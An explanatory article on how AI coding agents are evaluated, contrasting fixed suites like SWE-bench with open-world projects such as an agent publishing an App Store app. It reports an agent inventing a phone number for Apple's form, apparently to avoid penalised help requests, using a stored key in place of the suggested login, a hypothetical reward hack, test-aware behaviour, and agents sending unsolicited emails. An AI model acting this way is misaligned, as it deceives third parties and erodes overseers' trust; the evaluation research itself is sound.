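# Whether open-ended tasks measure AI coding ability better than fixed test suites

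## How coding agents are tested, and what "open-ended" means

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Researchers and companies mostly compare coding agents on fixed test suites. A fixed test suite is a set of tasks chosen in advance, each marked as passed or failed by prewritten automatic tests that are the same for every model. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Since about 2025, several groups have also set agents single large projects, such as writing a compiler or publishing a phone app, and then studied in detail what the agents did. Researchers disagree about whether such projects measure coding ability better than test suites do, partly because people use "open-ended" to mean several things.

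A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and turns its text into actions. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one scaffold, SWE-agent, with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Any score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of bug-fixing tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

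### One task, from bug report to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these test suites with *SWE-bench*. They took their tasks from GitHub, the website where programmers share and discuss code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular projects in the Python language and kept only those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

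One of them, which OpenAI gives as an example of a good task, comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report contains a few lines of code and the error message. The agent receives this report and a snapshot of the whole SymPy repository from before the human fix. It has to find the fault and edit the files to fix it. Its edits form a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Finding the fault is a good part of the work, since the average repository in the suite has 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes about 33.

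The agent is scored on hidden tests, which it never sees. When the agent finishes, the scoring software restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. A patch that still fails to apply after an automatic repair attempt scores zero.

The hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For the SymPy task, the new test is a single line checking that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the formula 2x/(x−1). Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. No one reads the agent's code, and the agent gets no credit unless every test in both groups passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure.

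A task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, shows how a plausible patch can fail. The bug affected the formatting of one heading when a certain setting was on. A model trained by Jimenez and colleagues edited the correct function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that ran with the setting off. In principle, any patch that produces the tested behaviour will pass, even if it works differently from the human fix.

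The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files for it and it wrote a patch in one go, so it was not working as an agent. SWE-agent, the same group's first agent for these tasks, solved 12.47%, according to SWE-bench's website. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists successors to SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Verified (500 of the tasks, checked by human programmers), SWE-bench Multimodal (visual material), SWE-bench Pro (longer tasks and more programming languages), SWE-rebench (over 32,000 tasks without human checking) and Terminal-Bench (many kinds of command-line work). Auditors have since questioned the tests in both Verified and Pro, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed".

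### What can go wrong with a score

Gorinova and colleagues report headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. As scores climb, a benchmark approaches saturation, the point at which the best models score too high to be distinguished. High scores may also be partly due to contamination, which means that a task or its solution was in a model's training data. SWE-bench is vulnerable to this because its repositories are public and half the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code and probably on the issues.

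Reward hacking means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the intended work. In the SymPy task, an agent could add a line that returns the right formula for the exact text in the bug report instead of fixing the underlying fault. The new test would pass, but `kernS` would still crash on similar input.

Even an honest score on sound tests can mislead people who read too much into it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its users say it measures. About 87% of the tasks in Verified are bug fixes, and annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of all the tasks in less than an hour. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. It would be much weaker evidence that they can design a system or work in a company's private code.

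### From quiz questions to open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluation methods into five levels, with SWE-bench in the third. The simplest are question-and-answer benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. These are easy to grade, but Kapoor and colleagues point out in the essay version of the paper that people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions in real use. Open-ended chat benchmarks come next, and they allow freer answers but stop after one or a few exchanges. Outcome-only agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, set practical tasks and record only whether the agent succeeded. Agent benchmarks with log analysis also examine the step-by-step record of what the agent did, which can expose errors and reward hacking that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. Their tasks are still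 predefined and run in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from real users and services.

The most open-ended tests are what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, in which agents attempt a few long, messy, realistic tasks and researchers study the logs closely. In the group's first experiment, an agent built a simple app and got it published in Apple's App Store. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which they would have missed if they had recorded only that it succeeded. But such runs are hard to repeat and cannot cleanly rank one model against another, and the group wants them to complement benchmarks rather than replace them.

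The group classifies evaluations along five dimensions. The table applies them to SWE-bench Verified and to one of the best-known open-world projects, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch for about $20,000.

| Dimension | SWE-bench Verified | Carlini's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: a live setting or a sandbox? | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| Complexity and duration: how long and how interdependent is the work? | Under an hour for an engineer in about 90% of tasks | Two weeks of agent work on one program |
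| Number of tasks | 500 | One |
| Human intervention: may people help with incidental obstacles? | No, only set up the environment | Yes; the human role was monitoring |
| Method of evaluation | Percentage of tasks that pass every test | Qualitative study, alongside standard compiler tests |

The two do not differ at all in openness. Kapoor and colleagues still count the compiler as an open-world evaluation because they go by the overall pattern rather than any single dimension. The same set of tasks can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how it is graded. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of long professional assignments, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results by hand. But most published GDPval scores come from a version graded by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, and that version looks much more like SWE-bench.

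"Open-world" describes a way of testing, while "open-ended" is better reserved for tasks with many acceptable results that are not fully specified in advance. A project often fits one term but not the other. The compiler project was open-world, but Kapoor and colleagues reasonably describe its task as well specified, because a C compiler has to translate C programs correctly and existing test collections can check whether it does. The app project was only partly open-ended. The agent could build any simple app, but success was defined exactly as the app appearing in the store.

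### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who argue that agents need "open-ended" tests may be objecting that ordinary benchmark tasks are too short, too tightly specified, too familiar or too easy. These complaints are separate, since a task can be long, loosely specified, unfamiliar or hard without being any of the other three, as some invented examples show.

A long task isn't necessarily open-ended. For example, an agent might have to convert 4,000 files from one testing library to another, using a table that gives the replacement for every command. The job may run for days, but the right result is fully determined, the libraries are old and widely used, and no single step is hard. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much work a task involves. The App Store experiment lasted ten days, but the agent spent about 45 minutes building and submitting the app and nearly all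 the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

A loosely specified task can be short. "Make the error messages in this small program friendlier" is an easy, familiar task that takes ten minutes, but hundreds of different results would be acceptable. A real bug can also be described to an agent more or less precisely. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives the example of a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, that can be fixed by changing one line. Simulated users present the bug to the agent, including a vague requester and an expert nitpicker whose first message names the file and function to inspect. The fix is equally short either way, but the agent has more to work out with the vague requester.

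Novelty can refer to the task or the solution. Task novelty means that the problem is new to the model. Suppose someone invents a small programming language, writes a two-page manual, and the next day asks an agent to sort a list of numbers in it. No model can have seen the language before, but the task is short, exact and probably easy for a model that can read the manual. Solution novelty means that the answer differs from known answers, even if the problem is old. An agent that sorts numbers in a familiar language by an unpublished method would show solution novelty on a task that is not novel.

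The last property is difficulty beyond what agents are known to manage, which a task can have even if it is ordinary in every other way. Suppose a 200-line program fails about once in a million runs because two of its processes write to the same memory at the same moment. Textbooks describe this type of fault, the repair is one line, and a long automatic test can confirm that the repair works. Suppose also that a specialist can find the fault in an afternoon, but every agent so far has failed to find it.

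Large projects tend to combine several of these properties, which makes their results hard to interpret. If an agent fails at a project that is long, vague, new and very hard, the result alone doesn't show which of the four properties caused the failure. Similarly, an agent that completes a huge but well-specified program has shown that it can keep working through a long task, but little about how it handles a vague request.

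### Three positions

Kapoor and colleagues argue for the first position, that long, realistic projects reveal abilities and failures that test suites miss. Like most supporters of this position, they want to use such projects alongside benchmarks. Those who hold the second position want to keep test suites and fix their flaws. Gorinova and colleagues, for instance, object to tests derived from one human solution. They propose testing for behaviour that many different solutions could produce, and reporting more fully the scaffold and settings behind each score. A third group wants tasks as large as these projects that can still be scored automatically, such as rebuilding an entire existing program.

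Some of their disagreements are empirical. Researchers can investigate how far test-suite scores reflect flaws in the tests, and whether two weeks of continuous work requires any ability that a few hundred one-hour tasks do not. Another question is how much of the large one-off projects was new and how much the models could have recalled from existing software. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone learns much from setting a task that looks impossible, and about who is competent to judge work that has no answer key. Most people who use these scores, though, mainly need to know whether either kind of test predicts how useful an agent will be on real work.

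## The case for open-ended tasks

The fullest argument for testing agents on large, realistic projects comes from Kapoor and colleagues, a group from universities, government, nonprofits and industry. They argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do in practice, and that better test suites would remove only some of the causes. They still see a use for benchmarks, since even a saturated one can help measure how efficiently and reliably agents work.

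### Why scores may be too high

A benchmark task needs an exact specification and an automatic check. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with the same two features, because it has a model attempt many tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. So any task exact enough for a benchmark can also be used for training. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to do well on a kind of benchmark task without gaining the broader ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

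Harbor, for example, is a platform for running evaluations that developers can also use for training. Keeping the test tasks secret is only a partial defence, because the training tasks may closely resemble them. Training a model to score well can even make it less useful. A model that always guesses will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that sometimes admits doubt, but it will be worse at helping a doctor make decisions.

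Developers can clearly train on benchmark-like tasks, but how much this inflates scores is an empirical question. Training on thousands of varied bug fixes might well make a model better at fixing bugs in general. Developers could also train on some open-world tasks. Getting an app into the App Store, for example, has an exact success criterion, so a developer could in principle train a model to do it, although each attempt would take days and use up the time of Apple's reviewers.

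Benchmarks also inflate scores by leaving out much of the mess of real work, such as vague requests and systems that the agent doesn't control. Designers can imitate some of this in a sandbox, but this gets harder as agents improve, because better agents find answers online or exploit bugs in the scoring. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the real setting can eventually be cheaper to use than an elaborate imitation, as well as more valid. For example, after researchers tested agents on simulated shops, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small real one in Anthropic's office.

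Benchmarks are also slow to repair. If a new model finds a loophole, the designers have to release a corrected version, which can take months, and then rerun older models on it to keep the scores comparable. Researchers who run a single project can look for such problems in a rehearsal or step in during the run.

### Why scores may be too low

Some abilities may appear only when an agent has a lot of time and money. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000, so a suite of 500 such tasks would cost half a million dollars per model. Benchmark designers therefore choose cheaper tasks, and their results can't show what agents would do with a larger budget. This is an argument against having many tasks rather than against automatic scoring, since designers could make each task large if a suite had only a few.

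Evaluators need many tasks mainly to estimate average performance. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more pressing for policy to know what agents can do at their best, given enough money and help getting past irrelevant obstacles. They call finding this out upper-bound elicitation. They reason that what is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common, and that an early demonstration gives institutions more time to adapt.

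The phrase "upper bound" is a little misleading, because one success proves only that agents can do at least that much. A failure proves less, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result. The argument also depends on expensive, assisted successes soon becoming routine. That has often happened in AI, but each task needs its own forecast.

Human help matters because agents often fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. A website may show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle to block bots), a service may limit the number of requests, or the model may refuse a step because of its usage policy. Benchmarks usually count these as failures. A person can clear such obstacles during a single run, but not across hundreds of tasks. But whether an obstacle is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a company wants to know whether it can leave an agent to work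 unattended, an agent that stops at every CAPTCHA has failed an important part of the test.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

Researchers who read the logs can catch reward hacking, and they can often tell an agent that nearly finished from one that never made progress. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes final outcomes as only a coarse indication of performance.

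Some of this analysis can be automated. The survey describes AgentBoard, which gives agents credit for completing subgoals that people marked in advance, and LlamaTouch, which checks whether an agent operating a phone reaches certain essential states. Both methods depend on how well the chosen steps represent the legitimate ways of doing the task. That is harder to ensure for an open-ended task, which may have many good approaches that nobody anticipated.

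Researchers can also read the logs of benchmark runs, and some do, so this argument supports reading logs more than it supports large projects. But an open-world evaluation has only a small number of runs, so researchers can study each one closely, and it gives agents more chances to do something unexpected.

### The App Store experiment

Kapoor and colleagues run their own evaluations under the name CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Other researchers had already tested agents' coding extensively, so the group's first experiment tested the steps between finished code and a released product. To release an iPhone app, a developer has to obtain certificates that identify who made it, write and publish a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots and a description, fill in compliance forms, and deal with Apple's reviewers. The researchers asked for a simple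 app because they mainly wanted to test these steps.

The agent consisted of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a scaffold that supports long-running tasks and can use a web browser. It worked on a virtual Mac, with administrator rights and control of the screen. The researchers gave it Apple developer, email and GitHub accounts. They checked on it once a day, and it could ask them for help. They recorded whether the app reached the store and how often people had to step in.

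They told the agent that this was a test and that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a serious problem when measuring whether a model behaves well. The group argues that this matters less when measuring ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

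Before the main run, the researchers did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50 in model usage fees. In the main run, the agent built a breathing exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app, then waited ten days for Apple's approval.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or to the experiment's own software:

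- Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so people had to approve these and log in to the developer account.
- OpenClaw crashed once, and someone had to restart it.
- The researchers had to approve the app's release, in line with Apple's policy.

The fifth was the agent's own fault. It could not find the login details for the Apple account, which the researchers had already given it, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details and completing the two-factor check. Instead of logging in, the agent searched its memory and found a stored access key that let it keep checking the app's status. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a failure of memory management rather than a gap in capability. That seems generous, because keeping track of information is one of the abilities that long tasks are supposed to test.

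Building and submitting the app cost only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, partly because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through the wait, unprompted, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (helper agents that did not need the run's full history) and keeping shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

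The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the missing login details but not for a phone number. The group suggests that its instructions may have contributed, since the agent knew that avoidable requests would count against it. If so, the scoring rule encouraged the agent to deceive Apple, the kind of side effect that critics of benchmarks worry about.

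The app worked, but its sound switch did nothing, and the agent's screenshot for the store page had obvious formatting errors. Apple still approved the app without raising any objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would have handled a rejection.

### What the experiment shows

The result is a poor measure of coding ability. The app was simple by design, and the useless sound switch suggests the agent had not tested its product thoroughly. Apple's approval is also weak evidence of quality, since the reviewers accepted visible defects. The compiler and browser projects, or a good test suite, would give better evidence of how well agents write software.

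The experiment is much better evidence about the work around coding. The agent moved between the command line and the browser, dealt with certificates and forms, and got a product through a review process it did not control. SWE-bench tests none of this. The agent needed help with the paperwork mostly where Apple requires a person, although it would have been reasonable beforehand to expect agents to write code well but get stuck on the paperwork. Still, this was one success with people on hand, so it doesn't tell us how often an agent would succeed.

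The group saw the result as an early warning about spam and told Apple about it four weeks before publication. The setup effort would not deter a spammer, who could do it once and then submit thousands of apps. App Store releases have since risen sharply. Developers released about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026, compared with about 600,000 in all of 2025, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Sellers's *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (2026). Downloads rose by only 2%, as Mendes notes in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (2026).

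Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reports that by October, small and mid-sized game studios were complaining of waits of up to several weeks for review. Apple told the site that it was handling an average of 378,000 submissions a week, with an average review time of 1.5 days. To keep up, it had expanded automation and strengthened abuse detection.

These figures fit the warning but don't confirm it, because they don't separate apps that agents submitted on their own, which the warning was about, from apps that people made with AI tools. The surge was also already apparent when Kapoor and colleagues published, since they mention signs that Apple's reviews had slowed.

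### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026, including the compiler. They found that almost all lacked at least one basic element, such as a clear statement of what was measured, a record of human help, public logs or an account of the cost. They make six recommendations to prevent the resulting problems.

| Recommendation | Problem it is meant to prevent |
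|---|---|
| State which ability the run tests and what would follow from success | People judge the same result by different standards. The compiler impressed those who asked how long agents can work productively, and disappointed those who expected production-quality software. |
| Allow help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how people gave it | Readers credit the agent with work that people did. |
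| Analyse the logs and publish them | Researchers miss shortcuts and false reports by the agent, and outsiders can't check their conclusions. |
| Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anomalies | People discover a harmful action too late. In AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. |
| Do dry runs first | Faults in the scaffold or hidden assumptions about the task spoil the main run. |
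| Report the cost | Readers can't judge whether a larger budget would have changed the result. |

The App Store experiment followed most of this advice, but it had no automatic monitor, so the invented phone number reached Apple. The record of interventions also depended on the researchers' judgement. For example, they classed the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault rather than a failure of the agent, and they acknowledge that this was a judgement call.

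Publishing logs is probably the most useful of the six for outsiders, because it lets them check the researchers' account without paying for a new run. But the logs can be enormous. An agent working for days may generate billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and delegate work to hundreds of subagents, according to *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading such logs. The paper demonstrates the tool on one run from CRUX's second study, tracing how the work unfolded, how the agent used its computing budget and how its subagents coordinated.

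### The limits its supporters accept

Much of the criticism of open-world evaluation comes from the people who do it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that an agent's best result may not show how it typically performs. An agent that succeeds once in fifty tries will look far more reliable than it is if its only reported run is the successful one. They suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, when extra runs are feasible. Their App Store experiment had only one full run, so it provides neither figure.

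It is also harder to tell what an agent achieved when people clear more obstacles for it, even with a careful record. Internet access causes a similar problem, because the agent may find a ready-made solution instead of working one out. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats the same task a year later may do better only because more people have published solutions, perhaps including the logs of earlier evaluations.

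Reading the logs does not guarantee finding everything important, and Kapoor and colleagues say their own analysis may have missed other notable behaviour. When a task has no simple test of success, an expert also has to spend a long time judging the result, which limits who can run such evaluations.

The researchers' own choices can affect the outcome too. CRUX's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found that agents could do the engineering for two research projects but not produce publishable research. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress, which could influence how they conduct such work. They want future teams to include "adversarial collaborators". One reader objected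 that the study tested a model together with its scaffold, so a failure might be due to either. The group had partly addressed this by repeating one project with a different model and scaffold, and the new agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

The most serious limitation for anyone choosing between coding agents is that these evaluations cannot reliably rank them. If one agent gets its app approved and another doesn't, the difference may be due to luck, a change in a website or a stricter reviewer. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for realism, because they think standardisation is partly why benchmarks are a poor guide to the most advanced abilities. Researchers could reduce the role of luck by repeating each project many times with every agent, but they would face the same costs that keep benchmark tasks small.

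## The case for fixed test suites

Fixed test suites are good for comparing agents, which open-world evaluations do badly. When many groups run their agents on the same tasks with the same tests, they can see which changes help, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun the tests. Current suites have serious flaws, but their supporters argue that designers can fix most of them while keeping the tasks fixed. Some fixes only require scoring old runs differently.

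### A shared target

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho credits the rapid progress of machine learning to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on common challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a task with a numerical measure of success, competitors and a public leaderboard.

These habits create a fast cycle. A researcher can download a leading entry, change one part, rerun it and see whether the score improves. If it does, everyone else can start from the better version. Donoho argues that the cycle needs all three habits. Without a common task, researchers who share data and code can check each other's work but have no agreed problem to improve on. Competitors in the $1 million Netflix Challenge had common data and a common measure but did not widely share their code, so they couldn't build on each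 other's methods.

Donoho suggests that much of the recent progress could have come without deep learning, given the same habits and investment. Nobody can test that, and computing power grew so much over the same years that it is hard to tell how much the habits contributed. The narrower claim, that a field improves faster when everyone can measure the same thing, is easier to accept. Kapoor and colleagues cite Donoho when they list what open-world evaluations lack.

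Test suites for coding agents only partly fit this description. SWE-bench's tasks and tests are public, but the companies with the strongest agents keep their models private, much as in the Netflix Challenge. Companies also often change the tests between models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Only a third of the agent results in a typical card were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model. The rest used a different benchmark, version, selection of tasks or test setup. Even scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, because evaluators use different scaffolds and reach the models through different services, some of which have bugs.

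Outsiders can still check a good deal, because SWE-bench's maintainers publish the result on every task for every submission. Using only these data, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) showed that the top agents solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and fail the same 51, which leaves 164 tasks that can separate them. *UTBoost* (2025) rescored the submissions to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the suite, with stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 48.33% to 46.33%, but it stayed in first place. Outsiders can inspect Carlini's compiler too, but they would have to pay for another run to find out whether another agent would have written a better one.

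### How many runs a comparison takes

If an agent attempts a project once and succeeds, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because an agent with that success rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding on its only run, which is the conventional cut-off for ruling out a rate. The upper limit is 100% because an agent that always succeeds would have produced the same result. After a single failure, the interval is 0% to 97.5%. More runs narrow the interval slowly. Five successes in five runs give 48% to 100%, and 20 in 20 give 83% to 100%.

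Comparing two agents takes many more runs. Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts and another in 70%. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A standard approximation for the number of runs each agent needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 independent runs for each agent. The table shows what these runs would cost at $1,000 each, roughly the price of the App Store experiment, and at $20,000 each, the price of the compiler.

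| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per agent | Cost for both agents at $1,000 a run | Cost for both agents at $20,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 | $42,000 | $840,000 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | $706,000 | $14.1 million |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | $2.9 million | $59 million |

A well-funded group could therefore detect a very large difference between two agents on a $1,000 project, but not the smaller differences that usually separate competing models.

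Short tasks are far cheaper to repeat. Several members of CRUX also worked on *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project to run many agents under the same conditions. It reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. At that price, the 706 runs in the middle row would cost about $1,300.

Evaluators learn about an agent's average ability across many problems when it attempts 353 different tasks. If it writes the same compiler 353 times instead, they learn how reliably it writes that compiler, which is less useful for most comparisons. When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can also compare them task by task, which usually reduces the number of runs they need.

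Scores on suites are noisy as well. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds and two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which made 60,000 runs. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at the setting that should in theory make a model's output the same every time, because small differences early in a run led the agent to a different solution. An apparent gain of two or three points from one pass through the suite may therefore be luck. But evaluators can measure this noise and average it out by running the suite several times, which they can rarely afford to do with large projects.

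### When one success is enough

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, its chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that every run fails. Over 20 runs, an agent with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent with a 20% success rate has a 99% chance. A reader who hears only that an agent eventually succeeded can't tell which of these agents it was. The same problem arises if 20 groups each attempt a project once and only the successful ones publish.

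Two common measures describe these extremes for a whole suite. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, the formula would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Developers therefore can't use an average score to predict how often an agent will succeed on a particular project.

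Kapoor and colleagues reply that one genuine success is enough to show feasibility, and they are right. Their point matters most when the user can easily recognise a success and the failures do little harm. An attacker who needs one working exploit can discard 19 that don't work. A company can do the same if it wants to translate an old program into a new language once and has good tests for the result. The success rate still affects the cost. At 5%, an agent needs 20 attempts on average, so a success costs $20,000 at $1,000 per attempt and $400,000 at $20,000 per attempt.

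The reply is much weaker when someone has to choose between two agents, measure progress or leave an agent to work unattended. If last year's model and this year's both had a 50% success rate on a project, the old one would fail and the new one succeed a quarter of the time. A company that depends on an agent every day also needs to know how often it fails and how much damage the failures do.

### How scoring causes saturation

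When the best agents all score near the top of a benchmark, designers usually replace it with a harder one. Dong and colleagues argue that much of this saturation comes from the scoring and that the tasks are still useful. They reanalysed published runs from eight benchmarks, most of which reduce each run to a pass or a fail. (Not all benchmarks do this. Of the 18 agent benchmarks in *AgentTime* (2026), 11 define a pass mark and seven report only a continuous score.) The researchers sorted the agents into tiers, grouping those that the results can't separate statistically.

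They point out that a pass-or-fail result contains too little information to separate similar agents and gives no credit for exceeding the pass mark.

SWE-bench Verified has the first problem. Its top ten agents span only 3.6 percentage points, and neighbours in the ranking differ by at most 1.4 points. The suite can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, so all ten agents fall into one tier. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

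Errors in the tests make the rankings even less meaningful. When Dong and colleagues applied stronger tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches failed. Correcting the scores cut the leading tier among the top 30 agents from 23 agents to five, so better tests help identify the strongest group. But the correction also reversed the order of eight of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Publishing tiers instead of individual ranks would make leaderboards less misleading.

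ALE-Bench is a clear example of the second problem. It consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. Its official score, which reflects how well they do, separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as passes or fails, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, by widely varying margins that the new score didn't record.

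Raising the pass mark didn't solve this. With the contest winner's result as the standard, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem, so a pass mark that high makes it almost impossible to compare the newest agents with older ones.

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising above the reference solution:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(x/b) / log(r/b)))

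In this formula, x is the agent's result, b is a baseline and r is the result of a strong reference solution, usually an expert's. G is 1 if the agent's work passes basic correctness tests and 0 if it doesn't, so a fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0. Matching the baseline scores 0 and matching the reference scores 1. Task scores are limited to between 0 and 3, and a benchmark's overall score is their average.

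Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert has made it four times as fast. The baseline is then 1 (no speedup) and the reference is 4. An agent that doubles the speed scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. The table compares this clipped log-ratio with two simpler scores. It covers only programs that still give correct answers.

| Speed compared with the original | Pass or fail against the expert | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
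|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times as fast | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 times as fast (the expert's result) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times as fast | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 256 times as fast | 1 | 85 | 3 |

The logarithm gives the same credit for each doubling of speed, whether the program started slow or fast. It also stops a few extreme results from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. The upper limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary. Without one, if an expert had improved a program's speed by only 0.1%, an agent that doubled it would score nearly 700. Dong and colleagues would also exclude tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline.

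The new score again separated the models into three tiers on ALE-Bench, and it agreed with the human contest ratings about as well as pass-or-fail scoring did. It helped less elsewhere. On AlgoTune, which tests whether models can speed up numerical programs, the number of tiers rose from two to three. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it fell from four to three, because pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models well. Credit for beating the reference is mainly useful when many agents have reached it.

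The researchers also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with four models and recorded quantities that the tests measure and then discard, such as running time. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. All three passed every run of a portfolio optimisation task, but Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times, against 1.3 times for the other two. The evidence for separating the tied models was much weaker across all 13 tasks. The measured quantities distinguished four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass-or-fail scoring did, and the additional result was borderline with only three runs per task.

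The biggest limitation is that most coding tasks have no such quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the 30 they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. A bug fix usually either works or doesn't. The score can therefore make benchmarks about speed or optimisation useful again, but it won't help much with SWE-bench Verified, the best-known suite, unless designers rewrite its tasks. Speed is also a poor measure of whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code.

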